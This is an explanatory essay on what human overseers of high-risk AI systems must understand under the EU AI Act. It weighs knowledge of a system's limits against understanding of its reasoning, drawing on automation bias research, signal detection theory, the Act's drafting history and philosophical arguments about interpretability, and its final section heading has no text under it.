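# What Human Oversight of High-Risk AI Requires: Knowing a System's Limits or Understanding Its Reasoning

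## Human oversight and two kinds of understanding

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system while it is in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, employers and police forces use AI systems to help decide whose scan a doctor reads first, who gets a loan, who gets an interview or whom officers hold in custody. Because an error may deprive someone of treatment, money or liberty, lawmakers have often required that a person monitor the system. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring, hiring and medical devices.

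People disagree about what that person has to understand. Some think she needs to know where the system fails and notice when it is failing, while others think she needs to know why it produced the output in front of her. People call both "understanding the system", but they require different information and training, and possibly a different kind of model.

### What oversight is and who does it

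Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight has two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Intervening means acting on the results by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or sending the model back for retraining.

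Oversight must be deliberate, so a hospital that relies on a nurse happening to notice an odd result has no oversight, however helpful it is when she does. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results. It is effective if harms become rarer and less severe, which a person's presence alone does not establish.

The overseer's job is to monitor the system in use and to intervene. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the overseer is typically an expert in the task itself, but can also be someone trained specifically to detect AI failures. In the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds that under the AI Act overseers may be employees who use the system in their own work or people from outside, while private end users have no duty of oversight.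 She also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves the system's outputs, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run by itself and can interrupt it.

A hypothetical hospital has bought a tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool is a neural network, a model that learned from many past films and whose workings nobody can read as a list of rules. It scores each new film for how likely disease is and flags the film if the score is high enough. A radiologist sees the film, the score, the flag and the patient's notes. She decides what goes into the report, and she can dismiss a flag or report disease the tool did not flag. In the AI Act's terms, the company that developed the tool is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the radiologist is the overseer. She is also the tool's user. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the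 same time.

### Three layers

The radiologist should not be the only person overseeing the tool. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight needs at least three layers: a real-time layer for individual outputs, a systemic layer for the system's behaviour over many cases, and a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. They describe these layers for a tool used to detect bleeding on head CT scans, but the layers apply to chest X-rays with little change.

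| Layer | Who oversees | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The image, the tool's flag and confidence score, earlier scans, the patient's history | Override or ignore the output, look again, ask for a second opinion, escalate urgently |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after software updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, narrow its use, suspend it |
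| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

The information available at these layers overlaps little. Suppose the tool starts missing more disease after a software update. If ten misses are spread over ten radiologists in a month, each radiologist will see an isolated slip, and only someone with the pooled records can see a pattern. But that person has not seen the current patient. Information about how often the tool fails, and on which films, therefore comes mostly from the provider's testing or from the systemic layer, and someone has to pass it on to the radiologists. The disagreement about understanding is sharpest for the radiologist, who must judge one output at a time, usually in a hurry.

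### Four conditions, one of them contested

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most widely used account in this literature of what an overseer needs for oversight to work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. A working stop button gives her that power. Formal authority may not be enough. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a job seeker's category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

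The overseer needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Fatigue and boredom both weaken it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

The overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and produced automated debt notices. Many employees let these notices through without proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) traces this to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

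The overseer also needs epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". She has to know that a risk is present and which action would reduce it.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which causal power, self-control and epistemic access together make the overseer morally responsible for what happens. This makes it more important to get epistemic access right. If a hospital gives its radiologist a stop button but not the knowledge to tell when to press it, her oversight will fail, and she will be the wrong person to blame for the failure.

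Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer with sufficient knowledge should understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, which risks exist and what her interventions would bring about. Understanding what the system is doing could mean knowing that it is underperforming on a certain kind of film, or knowing that it is reacting to a certain patch of the image. They leave the standard vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different knowledge, and they add that an overseer may be ignorant of some things as long as she knows enough to reach her goals. They say explainability could "arguably" improve epistemic access, but they do not make it part of the definition. They similarly read Article 14 of the AI Act as calling for an understanding of the system's limitations "though not necessarily all details".

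The two views disagree about what epistemic access requires. Hardly anyone denies that an overseer also needs working controls, a clear head and decent motives.

### Knowledge of limits and understanding of reasoning

Knowing a system's limits means knowing how well it performs, in which cases and under which conditions it fails, and what failure looks like. For example, a radiologist might know that a tool misses more disease on films taken at the bedside than on films from the X-ray room, and that when it misses disease, it usually shows a low score and no warning.

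Understanding a system's reasoning means knowing which factors or internal steps led it to a given output. A radiologist with this understanding could truthfully say, "The tool flagged this film because of the white patch at the base of the left lung."

A person can know a system's limits without understanding its reasoning, and the reverse is also possible. The sentence about bedside films rests on counting errors, and the radiologist could say it without knowing how the network works. The sentence about the white patch concerns a single film and doesn't establish how often the tool misses such patches or mistakes something harmless for one. The two kinds of understanding do overlap somewhat. If the radiologist learned that the tool was responding to a label that one clinic prints in the corner of its films, she would know a reason for its output and could also work out where it is likely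 to fail.

The literature on oversight often recommends both kinds of understanding together. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, propose a monitor that warns of possibly unfair outputs. They hope it will help people judge both the system's performance and whether its "decision logic was appropriate". EDPS recommends that systems supply confidence scores as well as a clear rationale for each decision. But the same document also warns, without resolving the tension, that explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI models understandable to people, may clarify routine decisions without showing when a system is beyond its limits, which is when oversight matters most.

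Overseers also ask for both kinds of understanding. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, then had them design their preferred interface. The participants wanted insight into the AI's capabilities and its decision process. Many had tried to re-mark every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One approach they felt better about was to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and use them to look for wrongly awarded points. This is useful evidence about what people want from such a job, but much weaker evidence about what they need, since a small group's wish for explanations does not show that explanations would have helped them find more grading errors.

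### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

An overseer has to use what she knows, but automation bias, the well-documented tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, can keep her from doing so. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description from psychology, in which people treat the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names the bias, which brings a concept from outside the law into a legal duty.

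EDPS describes an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists would have read these images competently alone, but their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among the experienced ones.

Laziness only partly explains why overseers stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn to other work, and that people grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. Staying alert for the remaining errors therefore becomes harder as the system improves.

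Telling the radiologist to distrust the tool would not solve the problem, because she would then overrule it when it is right, which would also harm patients. The usual target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues place this among the more demanding goals of oversight. A more modest goal is handover, where a person takes control once the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the overseer must find the bad outputs herself. Appropriate reliance requires her to find them and also accept the good ones, and at its best, the person and the system together outperform either alone.

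### Monitoring as signal detection

An overseer can rely on a system too much or too little, and a single score for "good oversight" will not show which. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore analyses the overseer's task with signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for decisions based on noisy evidence. Gaube and colleagues use the same theory in their account of monitoring.

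The signal, in this setting, is a wrong output from the AI system. For each output, the overseer either flags it as wrong or lets it pass. (The X-ray tool flags films; what counts here is whether the radiologist flags the tool's verdict.) Two proportions describe her record:

- the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs that she flags
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of right outputs that she flags

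The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as a shadow the tool seems to have ignored or a score that does not fit the patient's history. Wrong outputs give more of this evidence on average, but some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. In the simplest version, the amounts of evidence from right and wrong outputs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The overseer flags an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold she has set, knowingly or not.

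This yields two separate measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, so it captures how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

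The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose the radiologist flags 70% of the tool's wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones. Then z(0.70) is about 0.524 and z(0.20) is about −0.842. Her sensitivity is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37, and her criterion is −(0.524 − 0.842)/2, or about 0.16. The positive sign means she leans slightly towards letting outputs pass.

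By the same formulas, a colleague with the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1 flags only about 38% of the wrong outputs and about 5% of the right ones. He can tell good outputs from bad as well as she can, but he wants much more evidence before he objects, so he misses most of the errors.

Automation bias could affect either number. An overseer who defers to the machine may raise her threshold, which increases c. If she stops examining the film closely, she gathers less evidence, and d′ falls. The remedies differ, because a reminder to be more sceptical might correct a threshold but will not help someone who cannot tell a good output from a bad one.

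Plain accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who are right 84% and 74% of the time. The first has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the second has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, yet both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. The problem is worse for oversight because errors are often rare. If a tool is right 95% of the time, an overseer who never flags anything is also right 95% of the time.

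Rare errors also make the better measures hard to estimate precisely. If a hospital's records contain only 20 wrong outputs and the radiologist caught all of them, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The standard correction that Wixted describes would set H to 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975, but an estimate based on 20 cases would still be imprecise.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that an interface can shift a person's criterion without significantly changing their accuracy, which is why the two measures should be kept separate. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people working alone, those who received the AI's recommendation set a lower criterion for saying that the theme was there (by 0.19), and those who also received an explanation set a still lower one (by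 0.34). Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. An evaluation based only on accuracy would therefore have missed the change in the balance between false alarms and missed cases. The experiment does not measure how well overseers catch an AI's mistakes, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles and the signal they had to detect was the theme, not an AI error.

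In these terms, the two views differ on what raises d′. Knowing the tool's limits would raise it by helping the radiologist recognize which films to be suspicious of. It would also help her set c, since she should demand less evidence before objecting where the tool is often wrong. Understanding the tool's reasoning would raise d′ if bad reasons accompany wrong outputs often enough to serve as a warning. If the reasons look equally sensible whether the tool is right or wrong, reading them does not change d′, though it may still change how readily she says yes.

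## What the EU AI Act asks overseers to understand

The EU AI Act can be read as supporting both views. Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", which could support the view that the radiologist needs to know the X-ray tool's limits. The same article also requires them to interpret the output correctly, and the preamble mentions understanding "how the AI system works". Both passages could support the view that she needs to understand the tool's reasoning.

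Four parts of the Act are relevant to the dispute. Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 13 covers the information that providers give deployers, and Article 26(2) covers the choice of overseers. Recital 72, in the preamble, sets out the purpose of the transparency rules. Together they clearly require providers to make a system's limits understandable to the people who oversee it. Whether providers must also make its reasoning understandable depends mostly on what "interpret" means, which the Act never defines.

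### The five points of Article 14(4)

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text of Article 14(4), in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The provider therefore has to make the understanding possible. The radiologist has no legal test to pass, and how much she must be able to understand varies with the system and its risks.

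| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What she needs to know for it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the relevant capacities and limitations, monitor the system, detect and address anomalies | The system's limits |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output | A fact about people, herself included |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Disputed |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | When an output deserves it |
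| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | How to stop it, and when |

Point (a) comes close to defining knowledge of limits. A radiologist who knows that the tool misses more disease on bedside films understands one of its relevant limitations. But the point also covers "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and nobody can list unexpected failures in advance, so she must be able to notice new failures as well as remember known ones. The Act doesn't specify how she should do this. She might compare the tool's findings with her own reading, watch for a change in how often it flags films, or look at an explanation of its output if there is one.

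An overseer may also learn of an anomaly from someone else. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns point (a) into questions for anyone who builds or uses a hiring tool, including which anomalies must be reported to overseers, how overseers hear of them, and what level of AI literacy overseers need. This fits the layered picture of oversight, in which a pattern of errors often shows up only in pooled records.

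Point (b) is about the overseer's psychology. She could satisfy it without knowing anything about this particular tool, so it does not help either side. (Whether awareness of automation bias protects anyone from it is a matter for experiments.)

Points (d) and (e) give the overseer roughly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads Article 14 as a whole as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Neither (d) nor (e) sets out what the overseer must know before using this power, so she depends on what she has learned under (a) and (c). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that all five points assume a degree of control that is hard to establish over AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves.

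Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people must check the identification itself, and they can compare two photographs without knowing which facial features led the system to the match. The Act's most demanding oversight rule therefore requires more checking of the result and does not mention the system's reasons.

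### What it means to interpret an output

Point (c) fits both knowledge of how the tool performs and understanding of its reasoning. Suppose the tool gives a film a score of 0.8. The radiologist could interpret the score by knowing what it stands for. Perhaps 80% of films with that score turn out to show disease, or perhaps the score only means that the film ranks high enough to be flagged. She could also interpret the score by knowing what in the film produced it.

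Under the rest of point (c), overseers are to interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". One such tool would be a heat map that marks the parts of the film with the most influence on the score. But tools are only an example of what an overseer might take into account, and only the available ones count. A provider would not breach point (c) merely by offering no heat map, but it would if the radiologist could not interpret the score correctly without one.

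*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks Article 14 into 12 requirements and matches them with things that can go wrong. It matches point (c) with both outputs that are hard to interpret and overseers who lack skill or knowledge. These problems need different remedies. If radiologists misread a system's score because nobody told them what it measures, an hour of training may be enough, and an explanation tool might not help.

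*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes a more radical objection to the whole vocabulary, arguing that words such as "understand" and "interpret" present oversight as "a relationship between comprehending minds". This objection has some force against a duty to follow a system's reasoning, if the system doesn't really reason. It has much less force against point (a), because people can understand the limits of things that have no mind, as a crane operator understands a crane's load limits.

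### What the provider must disclose

Article 13 determines much of what an overseer can know, because it lists what providers must tell deployers. Under paragraph 1, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Here is the same verb again, and in this paragraph it carries no "where applicable". The instructions for use must then describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". Three items on that list apply to every high-risk system:

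- its intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider found in testing, with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights

If the provider knows that accuracy drops on bedside films, the second item requires it to tell the hospital. The instructions will not mention a drop that the provider did not know about and could not have foreseen, which is one reason point (a) of Article 14(4) also covers unexpected performance.

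The Act requires four further items only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". Two concern explanation and interpretation: the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret the output. The other two are the system's performance on specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. The qualifiers therefore apply to some information about the system's limits as well as to information about its reasons. For example, how well a tool works for elderly patients is clearly information about its limits, but the provider has to report it only "when appropriate".

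The words "where applicable" have a fairly clear meaning elsewhere in the same paragraph of Article 13. The instructions must give the contact details of the provider and, "where applicable", of its authorised representative. This wording does not require anyone to have a representative, and the duty on providers outside the EU to have one comes from a different article. By the same logic, a provider whose system can help explain its outputs must describe that ability, but a duty to build it in would have to come from another provision. The candidates are Article 13(1) and Article 14(4)(c), and both concern interpreting outputs. Article 13 lists explaining an output and interpreting it as separate items, which suggests that the drafters did not regard them as the same thing.

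Explanation methods can still help a provider comply. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documentation to accompany explanation algorithms and argues that it could help meet Article 13. This is a weaker claim than saying the Act requires such algorithms, and it fits the text well, because Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to cover any technical measures a provider supplies to help people interpret outputs.

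### From the deployer to the overseer

The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, in this case the hospital. They could be complete and correct, and the radiologist might still never read them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign it to suitable people.

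Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and requires the deployer to support them. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the competence as what is "necessary to understand the functioning of the AI system", but this is the paper's gloss, since Article 26(2) does not mention functioning. The competence has to be competence for oversight, so we have to go back to Article 14 to find out what the overseer should be competent at. Article 26(2) adds that the deployer is responsible for making sure the overseer has that knowledge. If the provider disclosed the problem with the bedside films but the radiologist has never heard about it, the hospital has failed to train her.

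Recital 72 contains the Act's best wording for the view that overseers need to understand a system's reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72* states that providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works", evaluate its functionality, and comprehend its strengths and limitations. The recital lists the workings and the limitations separately, so the drafters apparently thought that deployers should understand both.

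Recital 72 refers to understanding how an AI system works, but recitals are not binding. They guide the reading of the articles and cannot add a duty that the articles lack. Understanding how a system works also need not include understanding why it produced a particular output. A radiologist might know that her tool is a neural network, that it learned from films at five hospitals, and that its developers trained it to predict what radiologists had written in their reports. She would know in general how it works but still have no idea why it flagged the film in front of her. Most of the rest of recital 72 concerns limits: circumstances that create risks, uses that the provider rules out, and examples that illustrate the limitations.

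### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Parliament voted on its amendments in June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints the two versions side by side. Comparing them with the final text shows which ideas Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept when they agreed on the law.

| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
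|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a), depth of understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| 13(1), aim of transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Providers and users can "reasonably understand the system's functioning" | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
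| 13(1), technical means | No rule | Use "all technical means available" to make the output interpretable | No rule |
| 13(3)(b), explanations | No separate item | How far the system can explain its decisions | Where applicable, its capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output |
| 14(4)(e), stopping | A stop button or similar | A halt in a safe state, except where stopping would increase the risk or harm performance | A halt in a safe state, with no exception |

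The original draft of Article 14(4)(a) required overseers to "fully" understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, which nobody could have done. The developers of a neural network do not fully understand its limitations, so a hospital radiologist could hardly have done so. Parliament changed "fully" to "sufficiently" and narrowed the duty to "relevant" capacities and limitations. The final Act keeps "relevant" but changes "sufficiently" to "properly".

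Parliament wanted Article 13 to require much more than the Commission had proposed. Its version would have required providers to use every technical means available, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable to providers and users. Users would have had to know in general how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. A provider with a workable explanation method would have struggled to justify leaving it out. None of this is in the final Article 13(1), which repeats the Commission's proposal almost word for word.

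Some of Parliament's proposals for Article 13 have counterparts in recital 72, which mentions how the system works, illustrative examples of its limitations, and deployer actions that may influence its performance. Parliament also wanted Article 14(1) to require that overseers have AI literacy, support and authority. Article 26(2) of the final Act places similar requirements on deployers.

Parliament did not press for reasons in every provision, though. It left point (c) of Article 14(4) unchanged, and it proposed adding "where appropriate" to the entire list of limits in Article 13(3)(b), which would have weakened the disclosure of limits too. The final text does not apply that phrase to the three main items.

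This history is evidence against an implied duty to explain every output, since lawmakers had wording for a similar duty but did not adopt it. It is not conclusive, because negotiators drop wording for many reasons, including the belief that other wording already covers the point. A court would also look first at the adopted text and its purpose.

### Does the Act require explainable AI?

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) argues that the Act does not require explainable AI or ban black-box systems, and that it relies on documentation and human oversight to deal with opacity. The paper disagrees with the stronger claims commentators made while lawmakers were still negotiating, when some expected that providers would have to replace opaque models with transparent ones and others thought that explanation techniques would help opaque models comply.

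That analysis was of the draft, but it also fits the final text. No article requires an interpretable model. Article 13 requires a description of explanatory capabilities only where applicable, and Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example. The Act can still require an explanation in some cases, because the words "as appropriate and proportionate" can raise the standard as well as lower it. A hiring tool might, for example, rank an applicant 43rd out of 200. The recruiter has no later diagnosis to compare that rank with, and she can learn very little from the number alone. If she cannot interpret it correctly without knowing which factors produced it, Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) together would oblige the provider to tell her something about those factors. The explanation would be required only because she must be able to interpret the ranking.

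*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) offers a stronger reading of the Act. It holds that providers must design high-risk systems so that human operators can understand how the systems work, and that the Act promotes such transparency by design over post hoc explanation. The articles support neither claim. They require transparency sufficient for interpreting outputs, and only the recital mentions how a system works. They also do not rank transparent design above post hoc explanation, since the "tools and methods available" in Article 14(4)(c) can be post hoc. Parliament's version of Article 13(1) would have supported the first claim.

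The better argument for an explainability duty starts from the purpose of the law. On its policy page *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the rules by noting that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so people may struggle to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. A court that gave weight to this purpose could read "interpret" broadly. But a regulator could address the same concern by requiring either reasons for decisions or tests of how the system treats different groups, and much of what the Act requires is of the second kind.

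*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) suggests why computer scientists and lawyers keep misunderstanding each other about transparency. XAI researchers tend to treat it as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while the law treats it as a means to other things, such as accountability and the protection of rights. A method could therefore reveal a great deal about a model without helping the person who has to decide whether to overrule it. Article 13(1) supports this account of the law, since it ties the type and degree of transparency to what providers and deployers need to meet their own obligations.

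Gyevnar and colleagues also raise a practical problem that the final Act has not removed. Many explanation methods are themselves AI systems under the Act's definition. The researchers think an explanation tool and the model it explains should count as one unit, but warn that the law may treat them separately. They also found no guidance on how to certify an explanation as adequate. If a heat map points to the wrong part of the film, it is unclear whether the X-ray tool or a second product has failed its transparency requirement.

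Another worry, whether or not the Act requires explanations, is that the provider controls them. It chooses the explanation method, writes the instructions and decides what they emphasize. The radiologist reads the provider's account of its own product and cannot inspect the model to check it. A provider might therefore offer a plausible explanation instead of disclosure and keep everything else secret.

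Article 13 gives grounds for this worry, since all the information it requires comes from the provider, and none of it gives the hospital access to the model itself. Public authorities are in a better position because, as *High-risk AI transparency?* points out, the Act gives oversight bodies broad powers to obtain information, even where companies keep it from the public. Those powers are a real safeguard for compliance, but they don't help a radiologist decide about a single film. She depends on the provider for both explanations and accuracy figures. Her hospital can check the figures over time by comparing the tool's flags with later diagnoses, but it may have no way to check an explanation.

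### When the duties apply, and who will fill in the details

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the regulation moved the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission's official online text, which marks the regulation's changes, shows none in Articles 13 and 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the duties apply, contracts between companies will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does.

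The Commission's guidelines do not yet cover what overseers must understand. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 address only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a human in charge of it, because the law requires human oversight of systems already in that category.

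Technical standards may matter more than guidelines. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once such a standard appears in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A standard on oversight could therefore decide in practice what "interpret" means. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on how these bodies work. Her concern is understandable if technical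 committees will settle a question that lawmakers left open.

Spain's AI supervision agency has a non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025), which it plans to revise in light of the 2026 amendment. The agency leans towards the view that overseers need to understand a system's reasoning. It treats points (a) and (c) together as duties to understand the system, holds that monitoring a system requires knowing how it works, and calls for designs whose "reasoning mechanisms" people can interpret. For point (c) it recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. For example, an official might learn that a family would have qualified for aid if its income had been slightly lower.

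AESIA's guide goes beyond the law in places. It calls for overseers to understand capabilities and limitations "in detail", which is closer to the abandoned "fully" than to "properly". But its worked examples are closer to the view that overseers need to know a system's limits rather than understand its reasoning. In one example, a system proposes amounts of public aid. Officials receive information about its accuracy, its consistency across similar families and its compliance with aid policy, while applicants receive the reasons for their award. In another, doctors receive information that lets them confirm that an insulin pump's doses are having the right effect.

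The guide's most concrete proposal for addressing automation bias is that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which would deliberately produce some wrong outputs and be used only in test environments. The insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. A hospital could count the deliberate errors each doctor catches and the correct doses she rejects to estimate her hit rate and false-alarm rate before she oversees real patients' doses.

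## The case that knowing a system's limits is enough

The AI Act leaves room for the view that an overseer needs to know a system's limits but not its reasons. The best arguments for this view come from philosophers rather than from law, and many of these philosophers write about medicine, where people have long relied on things they could not explain. Their arguments aim to show that a person can responsibly oversee an opaque system if somebody has tested it well and told her the results, though none shows that explanations are worthless.

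### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for even longer than they have had modern brain scanners, and why it works is still uncertain. What justified these prescriptions was evidence that the drugs helped. The argument from medicine extends this to AI:

1. Doctors may rely on a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows, provided careful testing has shown that it works.
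2. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, test results are a better guide than the theories people offer to explain them.
3. Testing can establish an AI tool's accuracy on a defined task, much as a trial establishes a drug's effect.
4. Doctors may therefore rely on an opaque tool for the tasks on which it has tested well, and a general rule that medical AI must be explainable is unjustified.

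The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the history of breast cancer surgery supports that premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false, but they were delayed because the explanation was convincing. Something similar could happen with the X-ray tool if a radiologist who sees a plausible reason for each flag stops asking how often the flags are right.

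A tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, whereas an AI tool's accuracy can change with the X-ray machine, the mix of patients or a software update. Drug trial results do not transfer perfectly either, since real patients are often older and sicker than trial participants. Doctors manage this with approved uses, lists of patients who should not take the drug, and schemes for reporting side effects. The argument supports relying on an opaque AI tool only if the tool comes with equivalent safeguards.

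The argument that knowing a system's limits is enough also opposes only a general rule requiring explanations. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against explainability in medicine and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A tool that a radiologist oversees is less troubling, provided she can actually catch its errors.

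### What people want interpretability for

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and doubts that there is a "black box problem" at all. She argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve those ends in other ways. She concludes that people can use opaque algorithms responsibly, and that the debate should be about those ends wherever possible.

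An auditor who suspects that a hiring tool ranks women too low can compare its rankings of men and women with equivalent qualifications. If the women rank lower, she has found the problem. She needs the rankings and the qualifications to do this, but she doesn't need to know how the tool computes the rankings.

Knowing how a system computed a decision might not justify the decision anyway. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's point that the causal process inside a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". Similarly, a radiologist who suspects pneumonia could not justify her suspicion by reporting which of her neurons fired, even if the report were accurate.

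Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, agree that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is the wrong target, but they want more than error rates. They propose "algorithmic justifiability" instead, which is an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. For a flagged film, the algorithm would have to show what makes disease likely in this patient, which a table of past errors cannot do.

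In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) think Krishnan's conclusion is "too quick". They reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself and may also, like money, be useful for many purposes. The comparison with money matters for oversight because a general-purpose resource is most useful to someone who cannot say in advance what she will need. An auditor who already suspects sex discrimination can design a test for it, but a radiologist often does not know what kind of failure she is looking for. The comparison works only if explanations are sound, though.

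### Trusting a reliable process

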